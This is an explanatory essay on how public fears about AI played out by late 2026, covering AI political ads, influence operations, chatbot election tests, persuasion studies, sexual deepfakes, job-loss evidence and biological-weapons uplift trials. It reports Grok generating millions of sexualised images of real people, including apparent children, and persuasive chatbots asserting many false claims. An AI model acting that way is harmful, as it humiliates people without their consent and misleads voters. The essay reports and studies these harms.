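Some of the advertisements were obvious fantasies. In one, the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians hid inside a Trojan horse. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) describes another in which prominent critics of Donald Trump carried pitchforks on the White House lawn. Others looked realistic. A group opposed to El-Sayed, who is Muslim, showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". The advertisement carried an AI disclaimer.

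### "The sponsors lost, so the advertisements did nothing"

More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, and many of them lost. El-Sayed won in Michigan, and in Texas the Democrat James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, whose campaign had released a fake video of Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. The natural conclusion is the one in KPBS's headline, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

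But the election results can't show that AI advertisements fail. The Democrats won nationally by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and a Republican who lost by six points might have lost by seven without the advertisements. Campaigns that are behind may also be more willing to try something outrageous. Before Paxton lost to Talarico, he beat Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, in which an AI advertisement showed Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. If Paxton's defeat proved that AI advertisements fail, his primary victory would prove that they work.

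A proper estimate would need an experiment in which researchers randomly divided voters into three groups. One group would see an AI advertisement, another a conventional advertisement with the same message, and the third neither. Comparing the first and third groups would measure the effect of the AI advertisement. Comparing the first and second matters more here, because it would measure what AI added.

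Such an experiment would have to be very large. In a close race, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in a candidate's support is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

Here, 1.96 is the usual allowance for false positives and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a half-point effect would take four times as many people. Some races are decided by less than half a point, so an advertisement could change the result of one even if its effect were almost impossible to detect.

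Other reasons to think the advertisements did little are weaker. Strategists told reporters that many were too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Dallas, remembered thinking the ones he saw were clearly fake but couldn't remember what was in them. But an advertisement can influence people who later forget it, and a few interviews are weak evidence of how millions of voters reacted.

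### Foreign campaigns and what nobody has found yet

Using AI to write more posts doesn't ensure that real people will read them. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence the midterms, but the efforts appeared small. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles, according to the network-analysis firm Graphika. In early October, the Russian operation Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts, with more than 1,000 bots helping to spread them. It also targeted Israeli and French elections.

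Investigators may still find more attempts. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some might have gone unnoticed or been stopped quietly, and that targets have reasons not to publicise them. Researchers can't easily follow private messaging apps, and they depend on social media companies for data about activity on other platforms.

Fewer people were also looking for foreign influence operations in 2026. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, explains that the US government had cut much of its support for election security, including arrangements for sharing information about threats. AI companies set up their own election teams, which found some operations. No foreign operation is known to have succeeded, which is mildly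 reassuring, but it would be more reassuring if the old monitoring had still been in place.

### Chatbots that reject lies and draw them

The Brennan Center tested whether chatbots would support false claims about rigged voting machines and illegal voters, using text based on the social media feeds of people who deny election results. All six chatbots rejected the claims, even under pressure. Anthropic's Claude got a detail wrong while correctly explaining why nobody could rig an election by bribing one worker.

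Other testers had similar results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave vague or hedging answers to 22% of them. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all of them corrected the question. In early 2024, by contrast, PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* covered a study that found chatbots' election information inaccurate and misleading. The tests asked different questions, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

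Every image, video or audio tool that the Brennan Center tested made convincing false content, such as an official-looking memo about millions of ineligible voters or a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box. When the testers asked a tool from the company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it showed ordinary letters instead. The testers then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots.

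By October, ChatGPT had switched to cartoons for such requests. Gemini had become easier to abuse because it no longer put a visible watermark on its images. According to Ahmed, most chatbots also failed to recognise AI-made images, including ones they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

### Doubt about genuine recordings

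If anyone can fake a recording, a politician can more easily dismiss a real one. Legal scholars call this benefit to liars the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Trump claimed that his opponent Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) explains that the crowd was real.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians could regain support by calling real scandals fake. In their experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, in some cases with a denial from the politician. The denials won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but had no clear effect when they had seen a video. The researchers did this work before realistic AI video became common, so video evidence may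 now be less effective against such denials.

Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't show. That is plausible but hard to test. Americans have many reasons to distrust institutions, so a poll that found falling trust wouldn't show how much of the drop was due to fakes.

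### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can change someone's mind by answering their objections one at a time, without any faked pictures. The evidence that this works is much stronger than any evidence that campaign deepfakes change minds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 models. The statements covered 707 issues. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than a short written message from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 shifted it 52% more. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the average shift was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

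Ordinary GPT-4o conversations typically took less than ten minutes, but between 36% and 42% of their effect remained a month later.

The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, many of them false. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, roughly twice the usual share. Tailoring the argument to the individual made it less than a point more persuasive. This finding casts some doubt on a prediction by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who told KPBS that AI advertisements aimed at specific individuals would be more effective in future elections.

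Opinions about issues are easier to change than votes. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. A model that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were around 10 points in Canada and Poland, where people presumably had less fixed views of the candidates.

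Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Judged by added risk, this is more worrying than a large effect alone, because a campaign would otherwise have used human experts. A party can also run thousands of AI conversations at once.

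The people in these experiments had agreed to take part. Outside a study, most voters won't spend ten minutes arguing with a party's chatbot. If one voter in 50 did, and each was four points more favourable a month later, the average across all voters would move by only 0.08 points. But millions of people already ask chatbots about politics, so a company or government that quietly changed how a popular chatbot answered would already have an audience. Nobody has shown that this has changed an election. An ordinary user couldn't detect such a change from one conversation. To find it, researchers would need to put the same questions to each new version of the model.

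### Sexual images of real people

To affect an election, a deepfake has to reach many voters and change what some of them do. But a fake sexual image can humiliate the person in it as soon as a few classmates or colleagues see it, even if they all know it is fake.

In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of more than 20 girls into nudes. A juvenile court later gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation. Making such pictures by hand took skill and time, but with an app it takes only a photograph and a few seconds, which is why Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from AI as considerable.

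Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for the peer-reviewed study *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. Of those surveyed, 2.2% reported being victims and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images. Both figures could be too low, because victims may not know that an image exists and offenders have good reason to lie. The survey also predates the latest tools for making these images.

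UNICEF (2026) estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In the worst-affected countries, this happened to about one child in 25. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts see only part of what exists, but better searching alone is unlikely to explain an increase that large.

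According to a widely quoted official figure, NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, received 485,000 reports connected with generative AI in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had collected to train AI. The discovery was serious, but AI hadn't made those images, so the rise doesn't show a sevenfold increase in fakes.

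In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok published the results as replies, where the victims and everyone else could see them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualised" included images of people in underwear or swimwear, and it didn't establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Even if only a tenth did, that would be about 300,000 images.

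On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Within days, xAI said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The speed of that change suggests the company could have restricted the feature before releasing it.

Some laws were already on the way. In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of a person, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In February 2026, Britain made it an offence to create such an image, even if nobody shares it. A European Union ban on AI systems that generate such images, or child abuse material, is due to apply from 2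 December 2026.

Removing a faked sexual image within 48 hours is far better than nothing, but people can save and repost it in minutes. This makes the harm among the hardest to undo of those caused by faked content.

### Did the public fear the right use?

People were right that AI would make convincing fakes cheap to produce. Much of the debate then assumed that voters would be the main victims. In a poll before the midterms, 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Salon reports that 78% of registered voters wanted to ban AI content with deceptive claims about candidates. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertising.

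As early as 2019, the year GPT-2 was released, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without consent. The election polls didn't measure how much people worried about sexual images, but the politicians and journalists who discussed deepfakes mainly as a threat to democracy could have consulted this count. *Don't Panic Yet* warns that a focus on elections can draw attention away from other harms, and that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

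The election fear is still reasonable. A successful fake just before a close vote would be serious and hard to reverse, and Steinhauser expects that by 2028 voters won't be able to tell AI advertisements from real footage. A disclaimer would be an easy precaution, but it wouldn't help a girl whose classmates already know that the nude picture of her is fake, or someone using a persuasive chatbot that gets a third of its facts wrong.

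## Job losses

AI's effect on jobs is harder to trace than the harm from fake pictures, which the people shown in them usually discover. A graduate who misses out on a job because a company wanted fewer entry-level workers may never learn whether AI was a reason, and economists struggle to tell too.

Polls and studies also cover different periods. Pollsters ask about the next two decades, and most Americans expect fewer jobs. Most studies cover the years since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. So neither steady employment in 2026 nor a bad year for graduates settles whether a fear about 2046 is justified.

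One narrow fear about jobs is that AI is already making it harder for young people to get started in certain occupations. A broader fear is that AI will reduce the total number of jobs and push out experienced workers as well.

### How a capability becomes a lost job

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an established software company that uses AI to answer customers' questions. In the paper's model, the company gives a task to AI when computing and human checking together cost less than having a person do the work. Suppose an employee who earns $30 an hour takes ten minutes to answer a customer, which costs $5. An AI answer might cost 50 cents in computing and need three minutes of checking and correction, for a total of $2. If checking and correction took nine minutes, the AI answer would also cost $5, and the company would have no reason to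 switch. Unreliable AI therefore protects jobs only where its mistakes take a long time to find and fix.

Cheaper answers don't necessarily reduce employment. The company now needs three minutes of human work per answer instead of ten, so it would have to answer about 3.3 times as many questions to keep everyone busy. Customers probably don't have that many more questions, but companies might well order several times as much software if it became much cheaper. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "Jevons paradox" for cases where a lower price for some kind of work raises demand enough to increase employment. Faster scan readings can have a similar effect in radiology.

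If demand doesn't grow enough, the company has too many people, but it can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 15% of its staff leave in a year and it replaces only half of them, its workforce falls by 7.5%. This hurts applicants first, and they aren't included in layoff counts.

### Why losses appear before new jobs

New technology also creates work, but often at companies that don't exist yet. Esposito and Zhang used US census data to follow employment from 1978 to 1998, as computers spread. Firms operating before 1978 lost 5.69 million jobs. Firms that started in 1978 or later gained 43.13 million and employed 42% of all workers on company payrolls by 1998.

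A founder who writes software with AI may work alone for a year or more before hiring, while an established company can save labour as soon as its system works. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. Whether hours end up higher or lower than before depends on how much less people choose to work as they become richer.

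These encouraging results depend on the model's assumptions that people must check some of AI's work and that new products will still need people to develop and maintain them. In the past, people moved into new tasks that machines couldn't do. The broad fear is that future AI will learn the new tasks as quickly as people do, and data from 1978 to 1998 can't show whether that will happen. Esposito and Zhang also note that past adjustments could take a generation. Both work at micro1, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, so they have a stake in the subject.

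### How researchers measure exposure

Most of these studies begin by scoring occupations for exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could speed up. The usual scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate thousands of tasks in 2023. A task gets full credit if a general AI system could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It gets half credit if that would require extra software or the ability to interpret images, and no credit if AI couldn't halve the time. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks.

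Suppose an office worker spends 40% of her time on tasks with full credit, 40% on tasks with half credit, and 20% on tasks with none. Her score is

0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6

If tasks that need extra software got no credit, her score would be 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, she would count as exposed under the usual rule but not under the stricter one, even though her job and the AI were the same.

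*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used seven newer models to rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. In some versions, the models also received news and research about AI, facts about the workplace, and instructions to find the most time-consuming step. In some, the researchers adjusted the scores to fit records of what people use Claude for. The table shows how many US workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5.

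| Method | Workers (millions) | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings from 2023 | 36.2 | 27.7% |
| Seven models | 69.0 | 52.8% |
| Seven models, fitted to Claude usage | 49.9 | 38.2% |
| Seven models with added information | 39.0 | 29.9% |
| Seven models with added information, fitted to Claude usage | 30.1 | 23.0% |

The half-credit rule matters even more. Under the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million workers are exposed if tasks that need extra software or image understanding get no credit, and 74.1 million if those tasks get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give, because the choice depends on how much of AI's unrealised potential someone wants to count today.

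Scores for individual occupations can also change a lot. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 when the researchers used added information and Claude usage, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. A government that used such scores to decide who should get retraining would help quite different people depending on the method.

A claim that AI "threatens" a quarter or half of all jobs may therefore rest on a choice that few readers see. A job can be exposed to AI without disappearing, or even without anyone using AI for it. In the data that Mouchel and colleagues used, only 7.6% of tasks had enough recorded Claude use to count, although people may use other AI products for other tasks. The scores are also a poor guide to jobs that mainly involve physical work, such as driving a truck. Theusch, the Minnesota driver, has to worry about self-driving trucks, which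 are a different technology.

### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence for the narrow fear comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into fifths using the 2023 exposure ratings and compared their employment since ChatGPT's release.

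Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Total employment in the age group fell by 1.9%, not 19%, because jobs in less exposed occupations made up most of the difference. In exposed jobs, companies hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of employment in the sample, so even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would equal less than about 1.2% of the total. A serious problem for this age group could therefore be hard to see in national statistics.

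Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures of exposure to AI, and employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13%. Excluding technology companies made little difference. The decline was steepest in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment didn't follow the same pattern in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work. AI would produce this difference, but it isn't obvious that higher interest rates would.

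Another check weakens the case. When the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. The data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects. Or AI may be good at exactly what people learn in formal education, in which case accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

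Occupations exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its starting level.

Other national data only partly match the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey, and the smaller gap might have been due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP also has few very small companies as clients,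 so its data could miss young people who found work at start-ups.

### Is remote work the real cause?

The share of new hires who were junior began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The Harvard economist David Deming concludes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline, and he suspects remote work. Managers may find it harder to train beginners remotely.

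Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, which makes the effects of AI and remote work hard to separate. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tries to do so with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 in high-scoring occupations relative to low-scoring ones (two standard deviations apart). When the two were considered together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

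Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. OPB reports that an analysis by the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that remote work explained graduates' rising unemployment better than AI did.

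Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that accounting for remote work in their own data reduced their 18-point gap only to about 15 points. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, a pattern that remote work can't easily explain. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles rather than payrolls.

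Timing is strong evidence that AI did not start the decline in recent graduates' position in the job market. They had already been losing ground for years when the US Census Bureau first asked firms about AI use in September 2023. Only 3.7% of firms said they used it, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. But the early decline could reflect the end of the pandemic boom, and young workers' position has kept getting worse for more than three years since then. If remote work had caused all of it, the decline should have slowed once offices settled into a routine.

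The two explanations are also compatible. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate, routine tasks that a machine could read. An employer who learned to send out work this way in 2021 might find it easier to give the same tasks to an AI system in 2026. In that case, a study that attributes the whole effect to remote work would understate AI's current effect.

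The economist Jed Kolko called the research "collectively inconclusive" in 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*. His description fits the dispute over what is causing graduates' hiring problems. It is clearer that beginners face a harder market. Entry-level jobs made up 38.6% of postings on the recruitment site ZipRecruiter in March 2026, down from 43.4% three years earlier.

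### Graduates, non-graduates and other countries

Much of the news coverage is about graduates who can't find office work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) used a US household survey and found that in occupations exposed to AI, the number of young workers without a degree fell while the number of graduates rose. Unemployment among graduates in these occupations also rose, by 0.55 percentage points, so more of them were losing or leaving jobs even as others found them. In the ADP data, exposure was also associated with slower employment growth for workers up to age 30 in occupations with few graduates, which suggests that a few years' experience protects workers less in these occupations than in those with more graduates.

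These results weaken an argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, which concludes that AI is probably not the cause of rising unemployment among young people because it has risen for those with and without degrees. AI can also do much of the work of receptionists and file clerks, who often have no degree. More reassuringly, the institute reports that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years.

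Results outside the United States are also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a national study from Denmark that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. A British study found that companies highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior jobs. The Danish result counts more against the fear of widespread job losses than against the fear that beginners will lose work, because total employment can hold steady even if beginners find fewer jobs.

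Freelance work changed faster, perhaps because clients can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. According to the same report, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2%. Demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%, according to another study.

### The job market at the end of 2026

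US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists had expected them to add 90,000. One month's figure can't show whether AI is starting to cause mass unemployment, and the government often revises it.

The US job market looked better over the rest of the year. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment dipped to 4% and that the economy had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month through October, compared with fewer than 10,000 in 2025. Some of these jobs came from AI, because companies need builders and factory workers for new data centres. Construction firms had added 95,000 jobs by October, after a small loss in 2025.

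Low unemployment is weaker evidence against mass displacement so far than it looks. Retirements and tighter immigration mean that fewer people are competing for work, so unemployment can stay low even when hiring is poor. Some economists think the United States could keep unemployment steady with almost no new jobs. The ADP data are a better test, and they offer little support for the fear of mass displacement. Across all ages, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% overall.

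### More use, few visible results

Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that almost half of US workers use AI, while the Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms used it in 2023. The figures differ partly because the surveys came later, but also because employees can use a chatbot even if their company hasn't adopted AI. An employee who finishes a report early may take on more work or take a longer break, but the company won't cut staff in either case unless someone reorganises the work.

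Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10% to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help with the work of starting a company, but registering a business doesn't necessarily create jobs or sales. When they compared industries' job gains and losses up to early 2026, they found that exposure to language models made no visible difference at either existing or new workplaces. They admit that their model predicts this result while AI spreads slowly, and that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

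Pay hasn't moved much either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, though their data exclude bonuses and shares. If AI were making experienced staff far more valuable, companies might eventually have to pay them more, so flat pay suggests that AI's effects on output are still modest or that salaries adjust slowly.

### "AI agents still fail at real work"

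AI can't do a whole job unsupervised, as people who dismiss fears about job losses often point out. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that AI systems matched or beat experienced professionals nearly half the time on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so today's systems would probably score higher.

A system that fails half the time can still reduce the need for labour. Suppose a task takes an hour, and checking an AI's attempt takes ten minutes. The employee accepts half of the attempts and does the rest from scratch, so the average time is

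10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes

Two people could then do the work of three, even though AI couldn't replace any of them. If checking took half an hour, the average would be 60 minutes and nobody would save any time. To predict staffing, an employer should therefore measure how long checking takes, because a list of AI's mistakes doesn't show that.

The benchmark also overstates AI's abilities because someone has already defined each task, whereas an employee has to work out what a client wants, find missing information and notice when a request makes no sense. An AI agent could do well on every defined task in an accountant's week and still be a poor accountant. This is a good reason to doubt that companies will soon run without accountants, but it is less reassuring for trainees whose first two years would have consisted mostly of defined tasks.

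### What would confirm or weaken the broad fear

The data tentatively support the narrow fear. Young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, and AI is probably one of the reasons, but nobody has established how much it contributes. The harm is partly reversible because companies can start hiring beginners again. But a company that hires none for five years will later lack people with five years' experience, and the people who couldn't start their careers in that period can't get the time back.

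The fear that AI will cause broad job losses is still a forecast, and evidence by the end of 2028 could make it more or less likely. In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 35 to 40 grew about as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If growth in the most exposed jobs fell behind by more than about six percentage points, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence would be stronger if the gap also appeared in government surveys, remained after researchers accounted for education and remote work, and came with rising dismissals rather than only slower hiring.

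The broad fear would look weaker if AI use kept growing while the gap among young workers stopped widening, or if the gap remained only in jobs that people can do from home. Economists should also check the payrolls of companies founded since 2023. If those companies are hiring many beginners, figures from established employers will overstate the losses.

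## Biological weapons, and acting before there is proof

Economists can settle some of the argument about jobs by waiting for more payroll data, but waiting is a bad way to find out whether AI will help someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence might be an epidemic.

Years without an attack would also be weak evidence of safety. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one (0.99^10). An attack could do enormous harm, and the deaths would be irreversible. Most of the debate is therefore about whether AI gives useful help, what else an attacker would need, and how much AI adds to what people can already find online.

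### The early studies and the 2025 trial

The first public studies with human participants tested planning and looking things up. In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI each compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for the chatbot users. That September, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) judged that even the best models probably couldn't yet greatly increase the number of people able to use a catastrophic weapon.

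A beginner with a good written plan may still be unable to carry it out, since much laboratory skill comes from practice. Models had started to beat experts on written biology tests, but it was unclear whether those scores would translate into practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this in a real laboratory.

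Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

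| Completed the core sequence of tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |

Almost everyone failed, with or without AI. The groups were hard to compare with so few successes, so the researchers also combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the range includes a moderate hindrance as well as a large benefit. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The combined estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

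### What a null result can rule out

The trial is strong evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 couldn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. If the true completion rate with AI had been 27%, as the forecasters expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

The trial is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four. A headline saying that AI "made no difference" would therefore have overstated the result.

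The participants' results may also not show what a determined attacker could do. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. A more skilled group with more time might get more help from the same model.

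In other ways, the trial was easier than an attacker's task would be. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would need to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention, and would face filters when using an ordinary chatbot.

The results were out of date by the time they appeared in February 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in about the last two weeks of the study, and most of the work relied on older models. Models have improved a lot since then, though general benchmarks can't measure how much more the newer ones would help in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

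This delay is hard to avoid, because a careful trial takes months to run and more months to analyse, and companies release new models in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund this trial but had no authority over its design. The researchers had also registered their main comparison beforehand, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

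### What developers did without proof

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, while the trial's participants were still at work. It classified the system as "High" for biological and chemical risk, a label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and chose the label as a precaution.

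Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without thorough safeguards. The company trained it to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and added a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. OpenAI did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5 a few weeks later.

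Anthropic had faced a similar choice that May. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), its tests couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 with less evidence of danger, but in 2025 both companies released their models with restrictions.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which would take rare expertise to develop.

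Anthropic (2026) says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is below the second threshold. It treats the model as having reached the first, CB-1, because it is about as capable as earlier models that were treated the same way as a precaution. In discussing a closely related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company admitted that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model has passed CB-1. Anthropic thinks the risk of catastrophe is low but not negligible with its safeguards in place.

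Its case on CB-2 rests on specific weaknesses. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific mistakes that users without the right expertise didn't notice. These failures are relevant because they affect the ability in question, but they are also the kind of early failure that a later model may not repeat.

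In October, Anthropic also gave the CB-1 label to Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for large volumes of routine work. If the label is right, a cheap model now has an ability that once required the most advanced ones.

All of this is consistent with the trial. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with some technical background, the models are more than a year newer than those in the trial, and the company applies the label before it has proof. A larger trial with current models could still show that they help only a little.

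### Developers grade their own models

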